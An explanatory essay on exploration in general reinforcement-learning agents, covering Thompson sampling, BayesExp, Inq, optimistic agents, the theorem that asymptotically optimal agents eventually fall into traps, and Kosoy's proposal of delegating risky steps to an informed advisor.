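A Bayes-optimal agent averages over all its hypotheses before it acts, so it may never try an action if it gives enough weight to hypotheses that predict ruin. An agent could instead draw one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its weight, act for a while as if it were true, and then draw again. If the hypotheses that predict ruin had a total weight of 0.6, the agent would act on them only about 60% of the time.

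William Thompson proposed this method, now called Thompson sampling, in 1933 for choosing between options with unknown payouts. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that it also works, in a limited sense, for agents as general as AIXI. Leike and Hutter, one of those colleagues, had published the dogmatic prior a year earlier. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still names Thompson sampling as a way to reduce the harm from such priors.

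### Draw, commit, repeat

The algorithm has three steps.

1. Draw an environment ρ from the list, with a probability equal to its posterior weight.
2. For one effective horizon, follow the policy that would be best if ρ were the true environment.
3. Update the weights with everything observed, and return to step 1.

With γ = 0.99 and a horizon that covers 99% of the future's discounted weight, each block lasts 459 steps. Leike and colleagues shrink the uncovered share towards zero over time, so the blocks slowly get longer. When that share is 0.1%, a block lasts 688 steps.

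The agent has to keep acting on the same draw because some discoveries take many coordinated steps. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes a long corridor with a reward at one end, equally likely to be the left or the right. An agent that draws once and keeps to that draw walks straight to one end and learns where the reward is. If it instead drew again at every step, it would keep changing direction, and with each end 20 steps away, it would reach the reward within 20 steps only about once in a million attempts.

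### Why the agent keeps learning

If two hypotheses predict the same results for everything the agent does, their relative odds never change. A Bayes-optimal agent can settle on one course of action and never tell them apart. A sampler keeps acting on each hypothesis that keeps its weight, so two hypotheses can't both keep their weight if they disagree about what follows from either one's best policy.

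For this to help, the true hypothesis must keep some weight. Its weight never falls in a deterministic environment. Bad luck can lower it in a random one, but a large drop is unlikely. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, use the fact that the average of 1/w, where w is the true hypothesis's posterior weight, does not rise as evidence comes in. The chance that w ever drops to a tenth of its starting value is therefore at most one in ten, and the chance that it drops to a thousandth is at most one in a thousand.

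Leike explains the result by sorting hypotheses into three groups. Hypotheses in the first group lead to policies that are nearly optimal in the true environment. Those in the second overestimate what the agent can earn, and the agent discovers the error when it acts on them and the rewards fall short. Those in the third underestimate what it can earn. The agent may learn nothing by acting on one of these, since the environment may behave exactly as predicted along the cautious path. But when the agent draws a hypothesis from the first group, it earns more than the pessimistic hypotheses allow, so it assigns them less probability.

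That explanation is easiest to make precise when nothing is random. The general proof uses the fact that a Bayesian agent's predictions about its own course of action become accurate. The sampler's course of action is random, and at any time there is some chance that it will follow the best policy for a given surviving hypothesis for a whole horizon. An error about that policy would therefore show up as an error about its own behaviour. So if the truth μ and a drawn hypothesis ρ both keep their weight, they must come to agree about both of their best policies, which gives

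value of μ's policy in μ ≈ value of μ's policy in ρ ≤ value of ρ's policy in ρ ≈ value of ρ's policy in μ.

The inequality holds because ρ's policy is defined as the best one in ρ. Acting on ρ is then almost as good as acting on the truth, even if the agent never finds out which of the two is correct.

In the two-action example, the agent gave weight 0.4 to "B is safe" and 0.6 to "B is ruinous", and the Bayes-optimal choice was to take A forever. A sampler takes B in each block with probability 0.4. The chance that it still hasn't tried B after five blocks is about 8%. If B is safe, the sampler earns 1 per step once it has tried B, instead of 0.5.

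### Optimal on average, eventually

Leike and colleagues proved that the sampler is asymptotically optimal in mean. This means that the difference between the best value attainable from the agent's current situation and the value of its policy approaches zero over time, when averaged over the ways the random draws and the environment might have turned out. The theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence.

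The result also doesn't guarantee that the difference approaches zero in every run. In a counterexample by Leike and colleagues, one action gives a reward of 1/2 each time. The other starts a detour that leads to something better if a passage at its end has opened, and otherwise gives no reward. The agent considers one hypothesis for every k, in which the passage opens at step k, and one more, the true one, in which it never opens.

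Each detour rules out every hypothesis in which the passage has already opened, but infinitely many later dates remain possible. So with probability 1 the sampler keeps checking forever, though less and less often. Halfway through each detour, turning around would be its best choice, but it continues because it has committed to the drawn hypothesis. Each time, it loses at least (γ − γ²)/2 of value, or about 0.005 for γ = 0.99, and this loss per detour doesn't shrink with time.

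Leike expects that redrawing the hypothesis at every step could remove this flaw, given strong assumptions about discounting, but calls it very inefficient in practice, which fits the corridor example. The flaw is also minor compared with the benefit of never giving up exploration. In Orseau's similar example, AIXI eventually stops exploring and misses a later improvement that the sampler would find.

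A second result concerns regret, which here counts rewards without discounting. No agent can keep regret low in every environment. Suppose one door leads to a reward of 1 per step forever and another to 0 forever. Whichever door an agent chooses first, it is the wrong one in one of the two possible arrangements, and the agent's regret then grows by 1 every step.

Leike and colleagues therefore assume that the environment is recoverable. The definition compares an agent that follows the worst possible policy until step t and then switches to the best one with an agent that follows the best policy throughout. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected rewards from step t onwards shrinks to zero as t grows. Under this assumption and mild conditions on the discounting, the sampler's average regret per step approaches zero.

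Recoverability is a strict requirement when γ is constant. If a mistake always takes ten steps without reward to undo, an agent with γ = 0.99 loses about 10% of its value each time, however late the mistake happens, so the environment does not count as recoverable. The requirement is easier to meet if the agent's horizon grows. Leike and colleagues suggest discounting step t by e^(−√t)/√t. An agent that loses ten steps of reward then loses about 5% of its remaining value at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step one million.

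### Releasing the agents that had stopped

Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, the threatening environment D has weight 10/11 and the ordinary environments share the other 1/11. The sampler draws D in ten blocks out of eleven, on average, and follows the prescribed policy π. In the other blocks, it draws an ordinary environment and follows the best policy for that environment.

In the bit-prediction task, once the agent has seen enough of the sequence, the ordinary environments that still have much weight predict the next bits correctly. When the agent draws one of them, it guesses right where π would have guessed wrong and receives a reward of 1, which refutes D.

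With blocks of 459 steps, the agent waits about 5,000 steps on average for such a draw, and the chance that it is still obeying π after 50 blocks is below 1%. If the drawn policy agrees with π throughout a block, the agent learns nothing about the threat and has to wait for another draw.

Leike and colleagues add the caveat that a designer can include the whole Bayesian mixture as one of the hypotheses and give it a weight as close to 1 as they like. The weight then stays at that value, so the sampler takes Bayes-optimal actions most of the time. They mention this as a way to give Thompson sampling a nearly perfect Legg-Hutter intelligence score.

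With a dogmatic prior, the same step would bring back the trap. Suppose the dogmatic mixture is a single hypothesis with a weight of 0.999, and D and the ordinary environments divide the remaining 0.001 in the same proportions as before. The agent's overall predictions do not change, but it draws an ordinary environment only once in 11,000 blocks, or about once in five million steps. How the designer divides the mixture into hypotheses therefore affects a sampler's behaviour, but not that of a Bayes-optimal agent, which depends only on the mixture.

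The two sellers depend less on luck if they act on randomly drawn hypotheses. The seller who stopped experimenting after two refusals still believed there was a 6.4% chance that the high price was better. If it draws a new value of p for each customer, it charges the high price to about one customer in 16. A sale at that price raises the probability to 18% and another refusal lowers it to 2.6%, but it never reaches zero, so the seller never permanently stops charging the better price.

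The seller with two possible demand functions got stuck at a price of 1, where both functions give the same chance of a sale. A sampler instead charges 0.78 when it draws steep demand and 1.33 when it draws flat demand, and the functions give different chances of a sale at both prices. At 1.33, for example, the chance is 0.2 if demand is steep and 0.4 if it is flat. Thompson sampling therefore avoids the uninformative price, as the repairs by Harrison and colleagues did, but without anyone having to identify it.

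A false fear lasts longer when the agent's prior gives the true hypothesis less weight. Liu and Li study a case with two actions and two hypotheses. Action 2 gives a reward half the time under both hypotheses. Action 1 gives a reward slightly more often than that under the true hypothesis and slightly less often under the rival. Whenever the agent draws the rival, it takes action 2 and learns nothing, because that action's odds are the same under both hypotheses. Over T rounds, the agent's worst-case loss is proportional to √(T/p), where p is the prior weight on the true hypothesis, so cutting p to a quarter of its value doubles the loss.

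If an agent's prior gives enough weight to a false threat, the agent is unlikely to act on the truth in any practical number of draws. If the truth has a weight of one in a million, an agent that draws 1,000 times has a 0.1% chance of acting on it. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) notes that the hardest cases for Thompson sampling can be of this kind, with less prior weight on the truth as the number of rounds grows.

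### Threats and lures

Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step in a room with a closed door. Under one hypothesis, which has a weight of 0.01, there is treasure behind the door and an agent that enters will earn 1 per step forever. Under the other hypotheses, the door leads to a trap with no rewards and no way out. Nothing the agent sees in the room favours any hypothesis over the others, so the weights stay fixed.

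The Bayes-optimal agent values the door at 0.01 and stays where it is. It would enter only if it gave the treasure a weight above 0.5. The sampler has a 1% chance of drawing the treasure hypothesis in each block. When it does, it acts on that hypothesis for all 459 steps, so one draw is enough to take it through the door. The chance of at least one such draw is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, in 100 blocks and over 99% in 500.

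| Weight on treasure | Bayes-optimal agent | Blocks before the sampler enters, on average | Chance that it enters within 100 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Enters at once | 1.7 | Nearly 100% |
| 0.4 | Never enters | 2.5 | Nearly 100% |
| 1/11 | Never enters | 11 | 99.99% |
| 0.01 | Never enters | 100 | 63% |
| 0.0001 | Never enters | 10,000 | 1% |

The treasure hypothesis predicts a high reward from an untried action, but the table applies equally to threats, because a weight of 0.01 on treasure is the same belief as a weight of 0.99 on ruin. The second row is the two-action example, and the third has the same weights as the dogmatic prior. The random draw that leads an agent to test a false threat would also lead it into a trap if the threat were real. If D were true, the sampler would be in hell after about 5,000 steps, and AIXI would have been right to obey.

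Suppose a thousand agents each face a door of this kind, and their beliefs are well calibrated, so ten of the doors lead to treasure. If the agents are samplers, they all eventually enter, and their average reward falls to 0.01 per step, whereas Bayes-optimal agents would stay in their rooms and earn 0.5 per step.

This barely lowers the discounted value. Before its first draw, a sampler with γ = 0.99 can expect a value of 0.495, only 1% less than the 0.5 it would get by staying. The chance of disaster in the first block is 1%, and the agent gives almost no weight to the later blocks in which disaster becomes nearly certain.

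This isn't a failure under the theorem either. Once the agent is in the trap, every action is equally bad, so its policy is as good as any other and its shortfall is zero. Leike and colleagues say asymptotic optimality should be taken "with a grain of salt", because it gives an agent no reason to avoid traps and even requires it to explore them in case they contain "hidden treasure". Their regret theorem doesn't apply here, because an environment with an inescapable trap is not recoverable.

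Lures are much less of a problem when mistakes are not permanent. Liu and Li also consider a case where the rival hypothesis exaggerates the reward from action 2. When the agent draws the rival, it takes action 2 and sees the disappointing results, so each mistake also tests the rival. The worst-case loss is proportional to √(qT), where q is the rival's prior weight, so reducing q to a quarter of its value halves the loss.

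Even so, small errors in a prior can add up. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) compares samplers that start from slightly different priors. If the priors differ by δ in total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event), a sampler with the wrong prior can lose almost δH²/2 in reward over H steps. For δ = 0.001 and H = 100, that is nearly 5. The loss can grow with H² because a longer run has more draws that may go wrong and more steps that each wrong draw can affect.

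### Ignoring the stakes

A sampler's chance of acting on a hypothesis depends on the hypothesis's weight, not on how much there is to gain or lose. The diner who considered eating across the road for a slightly better meal could accept at most about a 1 in 100,000 risk of fatal poisoning. If they believed the risk was 1% and acted as a sampler, they would still have a 99% chance of drawing "the food is safe" and eating there on the first evening.

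On the other hand, predicting an enormous loss does not make a hypothesis more likely to guide a sampler. A hypothesis with a weight of one in a trillion could control a Bayes-optimal agent by predicting a large enough loss, but it would guide a sampler in only one block out of a trillion, on average.

A sampler that ignores the stakes can lose a lot of reward even without traps. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit problem with n + 1 arms. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1 − ε. Exactly one of the others gives 1, the rest give 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. For small ε, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls arm 1 forever and loses εn over n rounds. The sampler never pulls arm 1, because some other arm is best under every hypothesis. It tries the others until it finds the one that gives 1, losing about n/2 on average.

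With n = 100 and ε = 0.001, the Bayes-optimal agent loses 0.1 in the first 100 rounds and the sampler loses about 50. The sampler then earns 0.001 more per round, so it needs about 50,000 rounds to catch up. These figures assume the sampler makes a new draw every round. If it instead pulls each drawn arm for a block of 459 rounds, it needs more than 20 million rounds.

Thompson sampling does well here by another measure, the number of rounds in which the agent doesn't choose the best arm. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) proves that it makes at most twice as many such mistakes, on average, as any other policy, provided the arms are independent and each changes only when the agent pulls it. An early version of the language model GPT-5.6 produced the proof, which settles a conjecture previously proved only for two arms.

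The guarantee holds for any number of rounds and under geometric discounting, but a mistake that costs 0.001 counts as much as one that costs 1. In the bandit above, the Bayes-optimal agent makes a mistake in all of the first 100 rounds, and the sampler in only about half of them. (The theorem doesn't cover this bandit, because ruling out one arm makes the others more likely to pay.)

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* illustrates a similar weakness with a gambler who plays a many-armed machine while waiting for friends. If the gambler expects to get fewer pulls than there are arms, he or she should try a few arms and stick with the best of them. A sampler instead keeps searching for an arm that it will have no time to use.

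In another example from the *Tutorial*, one of k actions pays 1 and the others pay 0. A further action pays 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the winning action, so taking it once reveals which action wins. But it never pays more than 1/2, so it isn't the best action under any hypothesis, and the sampler never takes it. With 100 actions, the sampler needs about 50 trials to identify the winning action, instead of one.

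This follows because a sampler treats the hypothesis it is acting on as certain, and information has no value to an agent that is already certain. In the two-action example, a perfectly reliable report on whether B was safe would raise the Bayes-optimal agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so that agent would give up as much as 0.2 for it. A sampler would give up nothing for the report and would take B as soon as it drew the hypothesis that B was safe, even if a test that sacrificed little value could have shown that B was unsafe. As Leike points out, a sampler explores only along policies that are best under some hypothesis, so in some environments it never learns what its other actions would do.

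## Agents that explore until nothing is left to learn

Unlike a Thompson sampler, some agents take actions purely for what they might learn. Starting from any prior that gives the truth some weight, they develop accurate beliefs about untried actions in the long run, but exploring this thoroughly can be fatal in a world with traps.

### Measuring what there is to learn

An agent has learned something if its weights have changed. The usual measure of the change is the information gain,

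IG = Σ w(ν | h′) × log₂ [w(ν | h′) / w(ν | h)],

where h is the history before an observation, h′ is the history after it, and the sum runs over all hypotheses ν. The unit is the bit. The gain is zero if no weight changes and positive otherwise.

In the two-action example, the agent gives weight 0.4 to "B is safe" and 0.6 to "B is ruinous", and taking B once reveals which is true. If B is safe, the weight on "safe" rises from 0.4 to 1, a gain of log₂(1/0.4) = 1.32 bits. If B is ruinous, the gain is log₂(1/0.6) = 0.74 bits. The expected gain is 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.6 × 0.74, or about 0.97 bits, from B and zero from A. The alarm that rings with probability 0.9 if B is ruinous and 0.2 if it is safe would give an expected gain of 0.39 bits.

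*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) gives an equivalent formula, in which the expected gain is the average distance between each hypothesis's predictions and the mixture's. An action is therefore informative only if the hypotheses disagree about its results. Leike contrasts an agent that seeks information with one that seeks improbable observations and so gets distracted by noise. The latter could keep tossing a fair coin indefinitely, even when all its hypotheses agree that the coin is fair and an information-seeking agent would have no reason to continue.

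Information gain doesn't depend on rewards. A perfectly reliable report on B would bring the same 0.97 bits as taking B, so an agent that maximizes only information gain has no reason to prefer the report. Information gain also doesn't depend on which outcome the agent thinks is more likely. An agent that is 99% sure B is ruinous expects 0.08 bits from taking it, as does an agent that is 99% sure B is safe.

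### Exploring above a falling threshold

BayesExp, which adds deliberate exploration to AIXI, uses this measure to decide when to explore. *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that the agent tracks the reward it can expect and the information it could gain over the coming horizon. If the possible information gain exceeds a threshold, BayesExp follows the most informative policy for a whole effective horizon. Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action for one step and checks again. The threshold falls towards zero over time.

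Suppose the threshold at step t is 1/√t, which falls slowly enough for BayesExp's guarantee to hold under geometric discounting. If the agent is uncertain only about B, it starts exploring at the following times.

| Weight on "B is ruinous" | Expected gain from B, in bits | Step at which BayesExp starts exploring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 2 |
| 0.97 | 0.19 | 27 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 154 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0015 | about 460,000 |

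A Bayes-optimal agent would refuse B forever in all four cases. A strong fear delays BayesExp but can't stop it from trying B, because the expected gain from B stays the same while the threshold keeps falling.

Exploration becomes rarer because the agent runs out of things to learn. The information it can expect to gain over its lifetime is at most the entropy of its prior, which measures its initial uncertainty. If the prior has an entropy of 50 bits, the agent can expect at most 5,000 bursts of exploration that each have an expected gain of 0.01 bits or more.

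BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal. Let d(t) be the best value attainable from the agent's situation at step t minus the value of its policy. Strong asymptotic optimality requires that d(t) approach zero with probability 1 in every environment on the list. The weak version requires this only of the average of d(1), d(2), …, d(t). Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and another gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/3. An agent that takes the worse action at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better one otherwise, meets the weak standard here but not the strong one, because d(t) is at least (1 − γ)/3 whenever it takes the worse action.

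Each burst of exploration has to last a whole horizon, since a reward may appear only after a long detour. This is a problem for agents whose horizon grows over time. If an agent's horizon at step 1,000 is 1,000 steps, a single burst takes as long as its life so far and lowers its average performance significantly. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* gives a discount function with a growing horizon under which no deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal.

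### Why random exploration is not enough

Many practical learning algorithms explore by occasionally taking a random action. An agent that does so on 1% of steps forever never settles on the best policy. It is also unlikely to complete a long detour from its usual policy. If there are two actions, and the detour requires ten in a row that the usual policy wouldn't choose, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.005¹⁰, or about one in 10²³.

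The agent could instead explore with probability 1/t at step t. The chance of exploring shrinks to zero, but the agent still explores infinitely often. It almost never explores two steps in a row, though. The chance of exploring at both step t and step t + 1 is 1/(t(t + 1)), and these chances add up to only 1% over all steps from 100 onwards.

Another problem is that some opportunities to learn may become steadily rarer, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Suppose an untried action reveals something only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the agent explores at step t with probability 1/t. After step 1,000, its chance of exploring at any of those steps is at most 1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + …, or about 0.2%. A more slowly falling rate would catch these opportunities but could miss even rarer ones. An agent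 guided by information gain can explore when an opportunity arises, because that is when it expects to learn something.

Random exploration can work if it comes in bursts. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* describes an agent that normally acts on the first hypothesis in its list that it hasn't yet refuted. At step t, with probability 1/t, it starts a burst of about log t random actions. Under geometric discounting, this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. The weak standard allows it to miss opportunities that arise only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, because those steps make up a vanishing share of all steps.

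### Inq and the strong standard

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, an agent that meets the strong standard. Like BayesExp, Inq explores by following the most informative policies, but it never commits to a whole burst of exploration in advance.

Inq considers informative "expeditions" of every length, including ones it could have begun several steps ago. At any step, it takes the next action of a given m-step expedition with a probability of

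min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain},

where η is a constant. The first term limits the chance to 1/2 for a one-step expedition, 1/12 for two steps and 1/36 for three. It also ensures that all the chances add up to at most 1. Otherwise Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action. To complete a three-step expedition, it must randomly choose to continue at each step, which happens at most once in 46,656 attempts unless other expeditions happen to call for the same actions.

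The proof that no agent can meet the strong standard in all computable environments covers only deterministic policies. A deterministic agent can't keep taking long detours, because its value would drop each time. If it stops taking them, it will miss a reward that appears later at the end of one. Inq can keep taking detours while their probability shrinks to zero. A policy's value is an average over what might happen, so a one-in-a-million chance of a worthless detour lowers it by at most one millionth.

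The rest of the proof resembles the argument for BayesExp. Inq's prior gives slightly less weight to complex environments than the usual simplicity prior, which guarantees that the prior's entropy is finite. The expected information gain from every expedition therefore approaches zero, and so does the chance of exploring. Once the most informative expeditions yield almost no information, no other policy can yield much either, so Inq's predictions become accurate for every course of action within any fixed horizon.

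Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent's horizon stays bounded, and they suspect that no agent with an ever-growing horizon can meet the strong standard. Inq isn't computable, but an approximate version worked well in simulated grids with a single source of reward. It did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling in 10 × 10 grids. In 20 × 20 grids, it again matched BayesExp but outperformed Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling probably did worse because it acted at random whenever it drew a hypothesis that put the reward beyond its six-step planning horizon, while the other two agents kept visiting new cells.

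### Acting on the best that could be true

An optimistic agent explores without measuring information. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) starts with a finite list of deterministic environments. The agent picks the environment on the list that allows the highest reward and follows the best policy for it. If an observation contradicts that environment, the agent crosses it off and picks again. In the two-action example, the agent takes B immediately, no matter how little weight it gives to "B is safe".

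Each contradiction removes one environment from a finite list, so the agent eventually stops switching. The environment it settles on correctly predicts everything that follows, including the rewards. Because the agent always picks the remaining environment that offers the most reward and never removes the true one, from then on it earns at least as much as the best policy could in the true environment. If γ is 0.99 and there are ten hypotheses, there are at most about 4,600 steps on which the agent falls short of the best value by more than 1% of the highest possible total.

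In random environments, the observations may never completely rule out a false hypothesis. The agent therefore discards a hypothesis when the probability it assigns to the history falls below a chosen fraction of the highest probability that any hypothesis assigns. With ten hypotheses and a fraction of 0.001, the agent is eventually close to optimal with a probability of at least 99.1%.

Sunehag and Hutter extend the result to some infinite lists, but the method doesn't work for the list of all computable environments. That list includes an environment in which the first use of B leads to a reward of 1 forever, another in which the second use does, and so on. Each time an optimistic agent refutes one of these, another is just as promising, so the agent may pursue nonexistent rewards forever.

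### Trying everything until something fatal happens

The ability to overcome any false fear has a drawback. Cohen and colleagues (2020) prove that if the true environment never offers near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 a strongly asymptotically optimal agent makes every event either happen or become inaccessible.

An event here is anything that an endless history either contains or doesn't, such as the agent's destruction. A context is a type of situation that a program could recognise from the history so far, such as standing at the edge of a cliff. An event remains accessible if some context recurs forever and some computable policy, followed from that context for a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least a fixed positive probability. Otherwise, the event has become inaccessible.

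The paper's condition on reward, the No Heaven Assumption, is that the value of the agent's situation never approaches 1. The agent can still receive any number of rewards of 1, as long as they don't fill nearly the whole horizon. For example, if rewards alternate between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the value is about 0.5.

The main step of the proof shows that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose a red button keeps coming within reach, but the agent presses it three times and then never again. Consider a second environment, identical to the true one except that the fourth press leads to a reward of 1 forever. This environment is computable if the true one is, so the agent must perform well in it too. The agent never presses the button a fourth time, so its experience is the same in both environments. In the second, it could get a value of 1 whenever the button is within reach,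 but it always gets noticeably less. This contradicts strong asymptotic optimality, so the agent must press the button a fourth time. The same argument applies to every later press, and a similar one covers any computable behaviour that lasts a fixed number of steps.

If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of causing the event, the chance that it hasn't happened is at most 37% after 100 separate attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. With infinitely many attempts, the event is certain.

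Whereas the dogmatic prior uses an untested threat to make an agent stay put, this proof uses the untested promise of a perfect reward to make the agent explore. The agent has to explore even if it thinks the promise is unlikely to be true, because it must do well in every computable environment, including those where the promise is true.

The event could be the agent's own destruction. A robot that keeps coming to the edge of a cliff must eventually try driving over it. It can avoid this only if it comes to have no recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it had no such opportunity. They compare it to a hospital patient whom staff won't trust with a pen. The term wouldn't suit a chess program, which may never have been able to destroy itself.

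For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the theorem covers only regularly accessible events, meaning those for which the opportunity arises on a positive share of all steps in the long run. Such an agent that reaches a cliff edge on one step in a hundred must eventually drive over it or stop having such regular opportunities. If it reaches the edge only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, it can stay back every time without contradicting the theorem. Cohen and colleagues add that BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling all try everything in the relevant sense, even in environments that do offer near-maximal reward forever.

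A Bayes-optimal agent can avoid this outcome by deciding that it has explored enough. In an example from the same paper, action 0 always pays 0.5, while action 1 pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that this step never comes. With γ = 0.9, trying action 1 at the start raises its expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. But if it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, a further try is worth at most about 0.455, less than the 0.5 from action 0. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring, given what happens to agents that don't. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and never testing it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out.

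### Why a trap counts as success

A trapped agent can meet even the strong standard, just as it can meet the weaker one guaranteed for Thompson sampling. For example, an agent that destroys itself at the first step meets the strong standard because no policy could do better from then on.

Comparing the agent with what it could have achieved from the start would rule this out, but the two-door example showed that no agent can pass that test in every environment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* calls the problem an apparently unavoidable consequence of learning in environments with traps. Leike states the choice in a sentence that the philosopher Toby Ord suggested: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

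Leike also points out a mismatch between the criterion and the agent's own goals. Asymptotic optimality ignores any finite number of steps, so an agent may waste its first billion steps and still meet the criterion. But an agent with γ = 0.99 puts 99% of its total discount weight on the next 459 steps. It may destroy itself at step 5,000 to meet a standard about a distant future that it valued at almost nothing at the start of its life.

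A proof of asymptotic optimality is good evidence that an agent won't be stuck with a false fear, but it is not evidence that the agent is safe to run.

### Assuming that the world forgives

The usual way to get around the theorem is to assume that the environment is ergodic, so that no mistake is permanent. This is reasonable for a video game that restarts after each loss and nearly so for a seller who can change prices back, but it is false for a robot near a cliff. Cohen and colleagues compare the ergodicity assumption with the common assumption that noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm that assumes a bell curve often does only slightly worse when the assumption is wrong, but one that assumes ergodicity may fail catastrophically because it disregards the outcomes that matter most.

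The regret theorem for Thompson sampling assumes recoverability, which means that the agent can regain most of its reward even if it can't return to every earlier state. A company that loses a factory to fire, for example, may be able to build another. The assumption is plausible when the future is long enough to make any single loss small, but it fails when a mistake permanently lowers the reward the agent can get.

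Some actions may be irreversible, so some methods for safe exploration let the agent take only actions from which it can probably return. Which actions qualify depends on the agent's beliefs about what it can undo. An agent with a dogmatic prior believes that it can't undo any departure from its policy, so the rule would keep it on that policy, just as the prior does.

Kosoy has suggested the weaker assumption that the world is mild enough at first for a weak learner. In a series of increasingly powerful learners, the first is so limited that it rarely falls into a trap. What it learns makes the world safe enough for the second, and so on. If the first learner has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster per step and runs for 10,000 steps, the total risk is about 1%. The second then starts with 10,000 steps of evidence about what to avoid.

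In support, Kosoy notes that evolution has tried out genes for billions of years without producing any that destroyed all life. Early experimenters with electricity and chemicals didn't know enough physics to rule out a catastrophe, and they benefited from their optimism. A critic replied that most species have died out, and that trial and error is a bad way to learn about nuclear war. Kosoy answered that people already know enough to avoid that experiment, which is how the assumption is meant to work. The historical record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because if evolution had destroyed all life, nobody would be here to discuss it.

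The assumption is most plausible when small dangers warn of large ones, as when a child who falls off a chair learns something about cliffs. It is least plausible for a danger that has no milder form. Kosoy also acknowledges a problem when one button leads to heaven, another leads to hell, and nothing shows which is which. Either arrangement would be harmless if the agent knew about it in advance. The problem arises because the agent must allow for both, so an assumption that rules it out has to restrict the agent's whole set of hypotheses rather than any one environment. The critic responded by keeping both arrangements and giving up asymptotic optimality.

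### One probability for discovery and ruin

These assumptions limit which worlds the agent might be in. Without them, no way of exploring can ensure that the agent both refutes a false threat and respects a true one. Suppose an agent can keep taking A for 0.5 per step, and let q be the probability that it ever takes B. Until it takes B, its experience is the same whether B is safe or ruinous, so q must be the same in both cases. The agent therefore refutes a false threat with probability q and respects a true one with probability 1 − q, so raising one probability lowers the other.

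For the Bayes-optimal agent with a weight of 0.6 on ruin, q is 0. For any agent that is asymptotically optimal in both worlds, q is 1, because an agent that might never take B would keep missing half of the possible reward if B were safe. Randomising can produce any value in between, but it can't make q high in one world and low in the other. So no policy working alone can always take B when it is safe and always avoid it when it is ruinous, if the two worlds look alike beforehand. To do better, the agent needs information that differs between the two worlds before it takes B, such as advice from someone who already knows what B does.

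## Letting an advisor take the risky step

Suppose the agent in the two-action example can let an advisor who knows what B does make its next choice. If B is safe, the advisor takes it with probability 0.5. If B is fatal, the advisor takes it with probability 0.001, perhaps by mistake. In both cases, the advisor otherwise takes A. The agent sees which action the advisor took and what followed.

The advisor's choice gives the agent evidence about ruin that its own choices can't. The agent starts with a 60% probability of ruin, or odds of 1.5. If the advisor takes B, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 0.001/0.5, which leaves 0.003. The probability of ruin therefore falls to 0.3% before any reward arrives, and the reward then removes the remaining doubt. If the advisor takes A, the odds nearly double and the probability of ruin rises to 75%.

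Asking once and then doing whatever looks best is worth about 0.60, compared with 0.50 for staying with A. The agent gains if B is safe and the advisor takes it, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. It loses everything with probability 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006. It can also ask several times, stopping as soon as the advisor takes B.

| Times asked | Chance that the advisor takes B, if B is safe | Chance that the advisor takes B, if B is fatal | Agent's weight on ruin if the advisor has taken only A |
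|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 75% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.3% | 92% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1% | 99.93% |

A lone agent's chance of ever taking B had to be the same in both worlds. If the agent can ask for advice up to ten times, the chance that someone takes B is 99.9% in one world and 1% in the other. The agent can also become almost certain that B is fatal without anyone taking it, which it could never do from experience with A alone.

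This depends on the agent believing the advisor is informed. If it thought the advisor would take B half the time even if B were fatal, asking once would be worth only 0.45, so it wouldn't ask. A hypothesis could also go untested because it predicts that asking is fatal. Researchers have dealt with this either by restricting the agent's hypotheses about the advisor or by making the agent ask regardless of what it expects to happen.

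### Between paranoia and traps

In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2017) proposed delegation as a way to avoid traps as well as "Bayesian paranoia", in which an agent's fears keep it from exploring. The agent doesn't know the environment or which outcomes count as good. The advisor knows both, but doesn't always act on that knowledge.

In Kosoy's example, one of three actions leads to a trap, one gives a reward of 0 and one gives a reward of 1. The agent doesn't know which is which, so it considers all six arrangements. The advisor almost never takes the fatal action, but it takes the best action only slightly more often than the one that gives 0, so its average reward is about 0.5 per step. The agent delegates to the advisor for a while, notes which action the advisor takes most often, and takes that action from then on. Its average reward ends up close to 1 per step.

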